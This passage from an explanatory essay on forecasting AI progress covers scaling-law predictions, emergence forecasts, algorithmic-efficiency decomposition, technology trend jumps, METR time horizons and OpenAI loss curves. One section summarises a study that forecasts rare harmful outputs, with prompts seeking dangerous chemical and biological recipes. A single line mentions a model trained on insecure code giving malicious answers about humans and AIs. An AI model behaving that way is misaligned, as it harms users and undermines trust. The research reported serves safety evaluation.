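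The team counted a task as predictable only if its scores formed a straight line after a particular transformation of the loss, so even a smooth S-shaped rise counted as irregular. The 39 percent is therefore not the success rate of forecasts in general. Some tasks may also have looked irregular because of how people ran the experiments. One reading test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar.

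In December 2025 researchers at Apple answered the charge of unreliability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from computing power:

−ln(score) = A / C^a

This formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that random guessing would score zero. They fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. Over 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 points on average, and by 5.6 points on the maths problems in GSM8K. In a comparison of methods, the direct method had an average relative error of 2.0 percent, against 6.4 or 6.7 percent for the two-step method, depending on its second curve.

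These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of computing power, which varied by task. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Their method predicts well how an ability will grow once it shows in test scores, but the hardest cases in the 2025 analysis are abilities that don't show in scores yet.

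*Small-Scale Experiments*, which has the same lead researcher as the 2025 analysis, takes a different approach. It relies on another group's 2025 report that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This makes loss a good way to compare two models, but it can't show what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached. Lourie and colleagues accept that the abilities themselves may be hard to predict.

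### Fine-tuning a small model to look ahead

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created one by fine-tuning models on the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made this happen earlier still.

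They described the score as flat until the loss L falls below a threshold T, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A × max(T − L, 0)

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

T = c + k (ln D)^a

The other letters are fitted constants. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted both equations together. They then extrapolated the second equation to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

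They tested this on copies of an open model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Almost all the copies scored no better than chance on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true ones, which the team found using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method could predict up to 4.3 times ahead in computing power for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only about twice ahead for the other two tests.

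An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. The team also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower. They estimated that reaching that loss would take a model more than four times as large, with 325 billion parameters (the range was 250 to 500 billion). They had no such model to check the forecast against.

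A fourfold lead is also far short of the thousandfold lead OpenAI had with HumanEval, as Snell and colleagues point out. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the development of an ability or brings out one that is already there. The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, than for a single task with readily available examples.

### Estimating rare behaviour from its most likely triggers

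A developer may also want to know how an existing model will behave when far more people use it. Tests usually involve hundreds or thousands of requests, while a popular model receives billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts behaviour too rare to show up in the tests.

Researchers estimated the probability p that a request produces a harmful answer, rather than checking once whether it does. Most requests have a tiny p, so much of the risk comes from the few with the highest p. The highest p grows with the number of requests, and they found that −ln p for the riskiest request falls roughly as a power of that number.

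Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests works once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 100,000. If p is the probability that the riskiest request works, −ln p has fallen by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If it falls by another sixth with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, it reaches 9.6 for 10,000 requests and 8.0 for 100,000. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then work about once in 15,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 3,000.

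In one set of experiments, the researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For misuse, when they used 900 requests to predict the highest p among 90,000, this rose to 86 percent. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been off by much more than that. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

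Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. The method also assumes that later requests will be like the ones tested, whereas real attackers adapt. Still, it addresses the problem that a model can already have a harmful behaviour nobody has seen, which can happen without any increase in model size.

### Forecasting a jump during training

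Models that differ only in their random seeds can gain the same ability at different times. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when each model would gain induction, the ability to copy repeated patterns. Induction takes two attention heads, the first to record previous words and the second to copy. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, notes that the first kind of head develops earlier in training. Howe used its development as an early sign of induction.

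Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. They gained induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A model counted as having gained it when its advantage in predicting repeated text was large enough at two checks in a row. An alarm set to go off when the score for the first head passed 0.10 typically gave 975 steps' notice, or about 15 percent of the length of training. The models set off the alarm in almost the same order as they gained induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Training loss ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

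Howe used the errors on 15 of the runs to set an interval that should cover 90 percent of new runs. The interval was 300 steps wide, and it covered all of the other 15. If the alarm went off at step 5,500, for example, the jump should come between steps 6,325 and 6,625. The timing didn't vary much to begin with. Without an alarm, a forecaster who always guessed the middle of the range would have been off by at most 875 steps, and the alarm narrowed that margin to 150.

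To test whether the warning sign also appears when no jump is coming, Howe trained 15 models that couldn't learn induction, ten because their text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language to cause false alarms, in which knowing the previous word helps even without repetition. All ten models that were trained on this language and couldn't learn induction developed the first head and set off the alarm.

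All ten false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required a slight improvement in copying at the same time. In models that could learn induction, the combined alarm came 1,900 steps before the jump. With the right alarm for each language, Howe had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, although the true rate could still be as high as about 9 percent.

For the blind tests, Howe published the rule before training the new models. On wider models with less repetition in their training text, the interval covered all ten jumps, against a pass mark of seven. On a new language, it covered nine out of ten. Neither test produced a false alarm.

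The fixed gap of 975 steps is less general than these results suggest, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm tended to come about 84 percent of the way to the jump. Howe therefore wrote a new rule, that the jump comes between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and tested it blind at another learning rate. All five jumps fell within the predicted intervals. The new rule is less precise than the old one. For an alarm at step 5,500, its interval runs from 6,105 to 7,480, which is more than four times as wide.

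In published copies of larger models from three families, the first head also appeared before induction did. But the five sets of Pythia models that Howe examined all acquired induction after about the same amount of text, so they can't be used to test whether this warning sign predicts differences in timing between runs.

Grokking was harder to forecast. In one collection of networks trained on arithmetic, no method could keep false alarms to 5 percent, because networks that would never generalise showed more signs of progress than those that were about to. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but in a follow-up test it largely detected changes Howe had made to the training.

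Howe doesn't claim the method is ready for the largest models. It works for one ability in small models, where the mechanism and its first part are known. For most of the abilities that worry researchers, they know of no such early sign. A company that trains its largest model once also has no blocked versions to check for false alarms. Howe thinks a library of blocked runs would be the most useful next step.

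### Abilities nobody has named

Each of these forecasts began with somebody choosing an ability to predict. OpenAI already had HumanEval, Snell's team had examples for fine-tuning, and Howe knew how induction works. Jones's method could probably have estimated how rarely a model trained on insecure code would give a malicious answer to a question about humans and AIs, but only if somebody had thought to ask such a model about something other than code.

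Testing for an ability doesn't always show whether a model has it. GPT-3's published arithmetic scores were a poor guide to what it could do once users got it to work step by step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expressed the general doubt more strongly in November 2026. OpenAI had just published a graph of the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

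This is too strong if taken literally. While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI correctly predicted the model's loss on the company's code and most of its HumanEval results. Together, these predictions forecast programming ability at a given loss. Snell and colleagues predicted loss thresholds directly, but on a different scale and for abilities that larger models already had. Outsiders had little chance to make predictions on OpenAI's scale because the company had kept most of the values private.

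The remark is much closer to the truth for the abilities people care about most. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on this scale, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The successful forecasts were about short programs, exam questions and copying patterns, and none gave a loss at which models would start to make mathematical discoveries.

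Many abilities may not appear at a fixed loss. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining. The base model's loss doesn't explain any abilities that GPT-5.2 has and GPT-4 lacks, and nobody could have predicted them from the loss alone.

Pachocki has forecast, on the same axis, that further transformative capabilities should appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't say which capabilities, so it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

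## How can progress be steady if discoveries are not?

The philosopher Karl Popper would probably have doubted that anyone could name the capabilities that Pachocki expects. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories that claim to predict the course of history. According to an article in Mises Wire, he argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it is influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by rational methods.

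Nobody can predict exactly how a discovery will work without making the discovery. Someone who predicted in 2015 exactly how the Transformer would work would have known how to build one, and so would have invented it two years early.

Popper's argument still allows some predictions about discoveries, because it is about their content, not their rate. People can also guess that something will work before they know how, as Radford's team did with in-context learning. In June 2020, someone could reasonably have predicted that users would find better ways to prompt GPT-3 within a year, without knowing that one of them was to make a fictional character work through sums. Trend-based forecasts are similar, since they give a level of performance and leave the method open. But Popper's argument doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay the same, because a discovery can also change how fast people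 make further discoveries.

### Averaging over many discoveries

Irregular discoveries can add up to steady progress if there are enough of them. Suppose that an average of N discoveries arrive each year, at random and independently, and that each makes training more efficient by some factor. The size of a discovery here means the logarithm of its factor, so a year's progress is the sum of the sizes. Let v be the spread of the sizes (their standard deviation) divided by their mean. Progress in a typical year then differs from the average by about

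√((1 + v²) / N)

as a share of that average. The 1 is there because the number of discoveries varies by chance, and the v² because their sizes differ.

| Discoveries a year (N) | Spread of sizes (v) | Yearly variation in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |

A spread of 3 is very uneven. It would arise, for example, if only one discovery in ten contributed anything, so 100 such discoveries give no steadier progress than ten equal ones. With only four discoveries a year, one year can easily bring twice as much progress as the next. But a decade would contain about 40 discoveries, and progress over the decade would vary by only 16 percent.

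The same formula applies to accidental and planned discoveries. A field that made all its discoveries by accident could progress more smoothly than one that planned them all, if the accidents were more numerous and about equal in size.

Independence matters more. A new tool or a funding cut can speed up or slow down all discoveries together. If the expected number of discoveries itself varies by a share s from year to year, the variation in progress becomes

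√((1 + v²) / N + s²)

With 10,000 discoveries of equal size a year, the first term is close to zero, but if s is 30 percent, progress still varies by 30 percent. Averaging also fails if the largest discovery tends to outweigh all the others combined.

### Two changes that account for most of the gain

In the NanoGPT speedrun, mostly ordinary changes added up to a 31-fold speedup, which looks like a case of many small discoveries. The longer history of language models may be different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the efficiency gains in that history to particular changes. They published their first results in November 2025 and revised the numbers in 2026.

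They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, they first ran ablations, experiments in which researchers undo one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

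Most of the differences were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. A better training algorithm gave 1.67, and a better way to represent word order gave 1.44. One of the variants whose success Noam Shazeer had attributed to divine benevolence gave 1.17.

The gains also overlapped. If they had multiplied, undoing four changes together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than an original Model T because the parts don't fit together. When they combined their small-scale measurements with published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, they got a factor of less than 100, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

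They then tested whether some gains grow with scale by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained both in many sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each with a loss floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases.

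If the old design has exponent a and the new one has exponent b, the factor by which the new design saves computation grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the computation that the old design needs. With these exponents, the power is 0.28, and every tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The team estimates that the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. A Transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. By the same formula, a tenfold increase in computation raises the advantage of the newer components by only about 10 percent.

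The other change that depends on scale is the Chinchilla correction. The team assumed that DeepMind's scaling law was right and calculated how much computation a developer would have wasted by following the earlier rule. They did not train any models for this estimate.

Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the results are as follows.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the logarithm |
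|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88 percent of the gain the team could reconstruct, and researchers planned both.

### How firm is the 88 percent?

The main weakness is the extrapolation. In the first version of the work, the team extrapolated to 10²³ operations from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating" and warns against relying too much on one paper. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to almost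 36,000. The two algorithmic changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so their share is much more certain than the total.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed the earlier scaling rule and then switched to Chinchilla's, though for many models it is unclear which rule the developers used.

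Another of their assumptions probably makes the 88 percent too low. They assume that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, give a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two higher estimates, a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The two estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with computation.

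The figure of 22,000 that the team set out to explain is also uncertain. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for a bias in the historical data could reduce it by about a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's post, whose author worked on the original estimate, the model behind that estimate assumed exponential growth over time. Some of the apparent smoothness of algorithmic progress therefore comes from that assumption.

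Better data is a rival explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text and measured loss on that text, so their experiments couldn't detect any benefit from better data. Millidge (2025) points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Qwen3, a recent model, trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while the older Llama 2 mostly saw random web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, part of the measured gain comes from training models on the kinds of things that people test.

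Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and comparing their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped too. Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold improvement expected from multiplying the separate gains.

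The conflict with the 88 percent figure is smaller than it seems. The oldest recipe in the comparison was GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer, and Patel and Han looked for the best model size at every budget, so their results could not reflect the switch from LSTMs or the Chinchilla correction. They also think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text.

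If data did account for much of the progress, averaging could still explain why that progress is steady, because improving a dataset involves many separate decisions about what to collect and what to throw out. On Gundlach and colleagues' account, there are far too few important discoveries for their effects to average out.

### How growing compute smooths the curve

Two equal discoveries in eleven years amount to an N of 0.18. By the averaging formula, yearly progress would then vary by about 235 percent of its average, with long periods without progress and an occasional leap. Progress is steadier if a discovery delivers its gain gradually. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, increases as developers use more computation, even without a new discovery. The computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and measured efficiency could rise along with them.

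How fast algorithms seem to improve therefore depends on what they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more computation than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

Somebody with a fixed computing budget therefore also sees much slower progress. Using the first version's numbers, Forethought puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold for the budgets of the time, a doubling about every 7 months. For a constant 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months, and most of it still comes from one change, the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in the whole period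 they studied, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

This makes compute a common cause of the kind that can stop averaging from smoothing progress. As long as budgets grow steadily, measured efficiency does too, and a forecaster who extends the trend will do well without understanding its cause. If chips, electricity or money ran short, growth in compute and much of the growth in efficiency would stop together. Treating them as independent sources of progress would make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

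Compute also affects when an old idea becomes useful. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had described in 1989. He found that the original paper still read much like a modern one. Training the network took three days in 1989 and about 90 seconds on his laptop. Using methods developed in the 33 years since, he cut its error rate by about 60 percent, but reducing it much further would have needed more data and a larger network. Karpathy gives much of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and storage cheaper, and sees tens of thousands of small eureka moments behind it instead of one big one.

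More compute can also make new ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. With the compute available by then, even a very bad implementation would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would soon notice, whereas in a small experiment the difference might look like a matter of tuning. Too little compute can likewise hide a good idea. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so someone who tried it in 2019 might have given up on the approach. If discoveries become visible at certain scales, steady growth in compute will help to set the pace of discovery, including accidental discovery.

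This explanation has limits. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Also, most of the evidence concerns pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scales too, but knows of no experiment that settles the question.

### Progress in other technologies

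AI isn't the only technology to have improved steadily through unpredictable inventions. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They describe the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks last, so progress after a lucky year starts from the new, lower cost. If costs followed a fixed trend line instead, a lucky year would not change the forecast for later years.

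To test this model, they went back to each possible year in the record, used only the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what had actually happened. If the shocks are independent, the squared error of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of changes should grow in proportion to

τ + τ² / m

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from not knowing the true slope. With five years of data, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead. For a forecast 20 years ahead, they are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from misjudging the slope. Anyone who extends a short AI trend far into the future faces the same problem.

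The errors did grow at about this rate, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years each tended to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond needed a model with correlated shocks to get the size of the errors right.

Their data also allow a rough check on the averaging model. The logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 in an average year, with a yearly variation of 0.24, or about half the average. An average of four equal, independent discoveries a year would produce the same pattern. Solar panel costs were much more erratic, with an average fall of 0.10 and a variation of 0.15 on the same scale. The variation also reflects material prices and market conditions, so it isn't a direct count of discoveries. But the data show that a technology can have a dependable long-run trend even when its yearly progress is uneven. If the yearly variations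 in transistor cost are independent, the total fall over ten years would vary by only about 15 percent.

Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They left out 13 other technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. Their record therefore covers only technologies that improved, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance that a technology will keep improving. Some of the 53 trends they studied also changed abruptly, as some AI trends have since 2024, but these changes were too small and rare to make the forecasts useless.

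### How often do trends jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for abrupt jumps in 38 trends, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once. It found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps supplied 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

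The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies.

Famous discoveries often caused no jump in the trends that AI Impacts examined. Penicillin didn't put American deaths from syphilis even ten years ahead of their previous trend. Chess programs made no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet didn't produce one in image recognition either, although only two years of earlier competition results were available for comparison.

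*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Most were big, deliberate projects, and whether several of them count as jumps depends on what people chose to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

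The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly far enough. Similarly, a model can improve without scoring higher on a test that gives credit only when every token of an answer is right. In both cases, a forecaster who followed the underlying improvement would have been less surprised than one who followed only the record or the test score.

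Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, for the same weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times, a jump that AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at once. To explain it, Grace points to a newly discovered source of energy and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Nobody could have predicted either from measurements of chemical explosives, however precise.

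## When have discoveries broken trends and forecasts?

No measure of AI has jumped as far as the power of explosives did with the atomic bomb in 1945. But three of the trends that forecasters watch most closely have sped up since 2024: combined scores on capability tests, METR's time horizon, and the fall in pretraining loss at OpenAI. An unexpected discovery could cause such a speedup, but so could more computing power, better elicitation, or a quirk of measurement.

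### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up around then, using four metrics. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The others are the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine learning code for unusual problems.

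To put mathematics tests of different difficulty on one scale, the analysts assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The analysts estimated all of these numbers together from the models' answers, then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

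They fitted eight curves to each metric, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so they compared the curves on later data. For ECI, they first fitted every curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each addition. They judged the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead, a period they had chosen in advance.

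Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions on three of the four metrics. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A forecast that missed only the higher start would be wrong by the same amount every year, but missing the faster improvement would make the error grow.

The pair of lines did well in the test, but nobody could have used it to forecast the break, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit the second line to. Several smooth upward curves also predicted well, so the data show an acceleration more clearly than a jump, and they don't establish the new rate.

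Epoch AI also warns that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more computation for each answer. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. The three metrics that sped up also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

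WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. That would explain the steady trend, but the record may also be too short to show a break, because it includes only about a year of models from before the change.

The break in the trend came after OpenAI's researchers had spent years looking for something like o1 and found it. Outsiders had no good way of knowing when the search would succeed.

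### From seven months to less than four

METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so small differences in its doubling time matter a lot. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | One hour becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 3.3 hours |
| 4 months | 8× | 8 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 16× | 16 hours |

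METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that METR had also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points. With a larger set of tasks, the estimate was about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

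The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. By then, public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR measured the 27-hour figure on newer and harder tasks, so it isn't exactly comparable to the 2025 figure, but the old trend was clearly too slow.

The estimate of the pace seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 percent, horizons would still grow between 8-fold and 13-fold a year. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies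 every horizon by the same number would shift the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, which could happen if METR recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The meaning of a doubling is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early speed-up may reflect models crossing this easy stretch. But the horizon has been above 30 minutes since early 2025, so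 this can't explain why growth stayed fast after that.

Several people expected the pace to slow. Reinforcement learning initially used a small share of training compute, so developers could scale it up very quickly. Once it made up a large share, it could grow only as fast as total training compute. *METR Time Horizons* forecast for this reason that growth would slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month trend in 2027. A 2025 comment on the forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made a similar argument and expected a one-time gain of less than a year's progress.

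The estimate of 3.6 months shows little sign of that slowdown by November 2026, though the forecast allowed for it to come in 2027. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* had pointed out some early evidence for it. The length of tasks that models could do 80 percent of the time, rather than half the time, seemed to be growing at its old rate again after OpenAI's o3. The forecasters had a reasonable account of what was driving progress, but they apparently misjudged how long it could continue or missed something else that replaced it.

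### Seven years of progress in one

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, with a break in February 2026. Before the break, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right token. A fall of 0.022 therefore means that this probability rises by about 2 percent on average (using the geometric mean), and a fall of 0.156 means it rises by about 17 percent.

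The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of roughly four to ten times. The period after the break is also short and contains few models.

This break is almost the reverse of the one in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and capability scores rose quickly while loss hardly moved. Loss began to improve again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3, as thezvi notes. But Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point.

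On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports. Models differ both in how well their base model predicts text and in how effectively they use long outputs to reach an answer. Capability tests let a model write as much as it needs, so both abilities raise its score. If OpenAI mainly improved its models' use of output until 2025 and mainly improved the base model in 2026, test scores could have risen at the same pace throughout.

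This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that reinforcement learning changed scores far more than loss. But it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, and the two changes to have roughly offset each other. A forecaster who saw only the test scores would have predicted the overall level correctly without knowing that its cause had changed.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had been falling steadily beforehand, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the shapes of the curves still help in judging possible causes.

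### Four explanations for the fall in loss

The fall could partly be an artefact of how it was measured. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that this explains the shape of the graph, and that OpenAI acknowledges having used only a small amount of text. thezvi doubts this explanation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort the graph. Suppose a model's losses on a text add up to 900. That is 0.90 per token if the text has 1,000 tokens. If a new method splits the same text into 950 tokens, an equally good model scores about 0.95 and looks worse. If the graph doesn't correct for the change, it may understate progress in 2024. But the change wouldn't produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

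The test text is all code, so a developer could also lower this loss by adding more or better code to its training data, without improving as much on other text. This is less likely to be the whole explanation given Anthropic's figures, which show a milder change in the same direction on different text.

The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then finished a model known as Spud around March 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A larger run could then combine the improvements made in the meantime with computing power that had been available for some time. gw considers this the default explanation, not an established fact.

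By a rough calculation, the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 looks less like a new era than like the company catching up with the scaling trend. Computing budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year, so the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law implies that loss should fall by nearly 7 percent a year, or about 0.06 starting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91. OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.022 a year until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. METR's two lines imply an average fall of nearly 0.05 a year over the whole period from the end of 2022 to November 2026, close to the predicted rate. The agreement is partly luck, because the exponent comes from much smaller models tested on different text.

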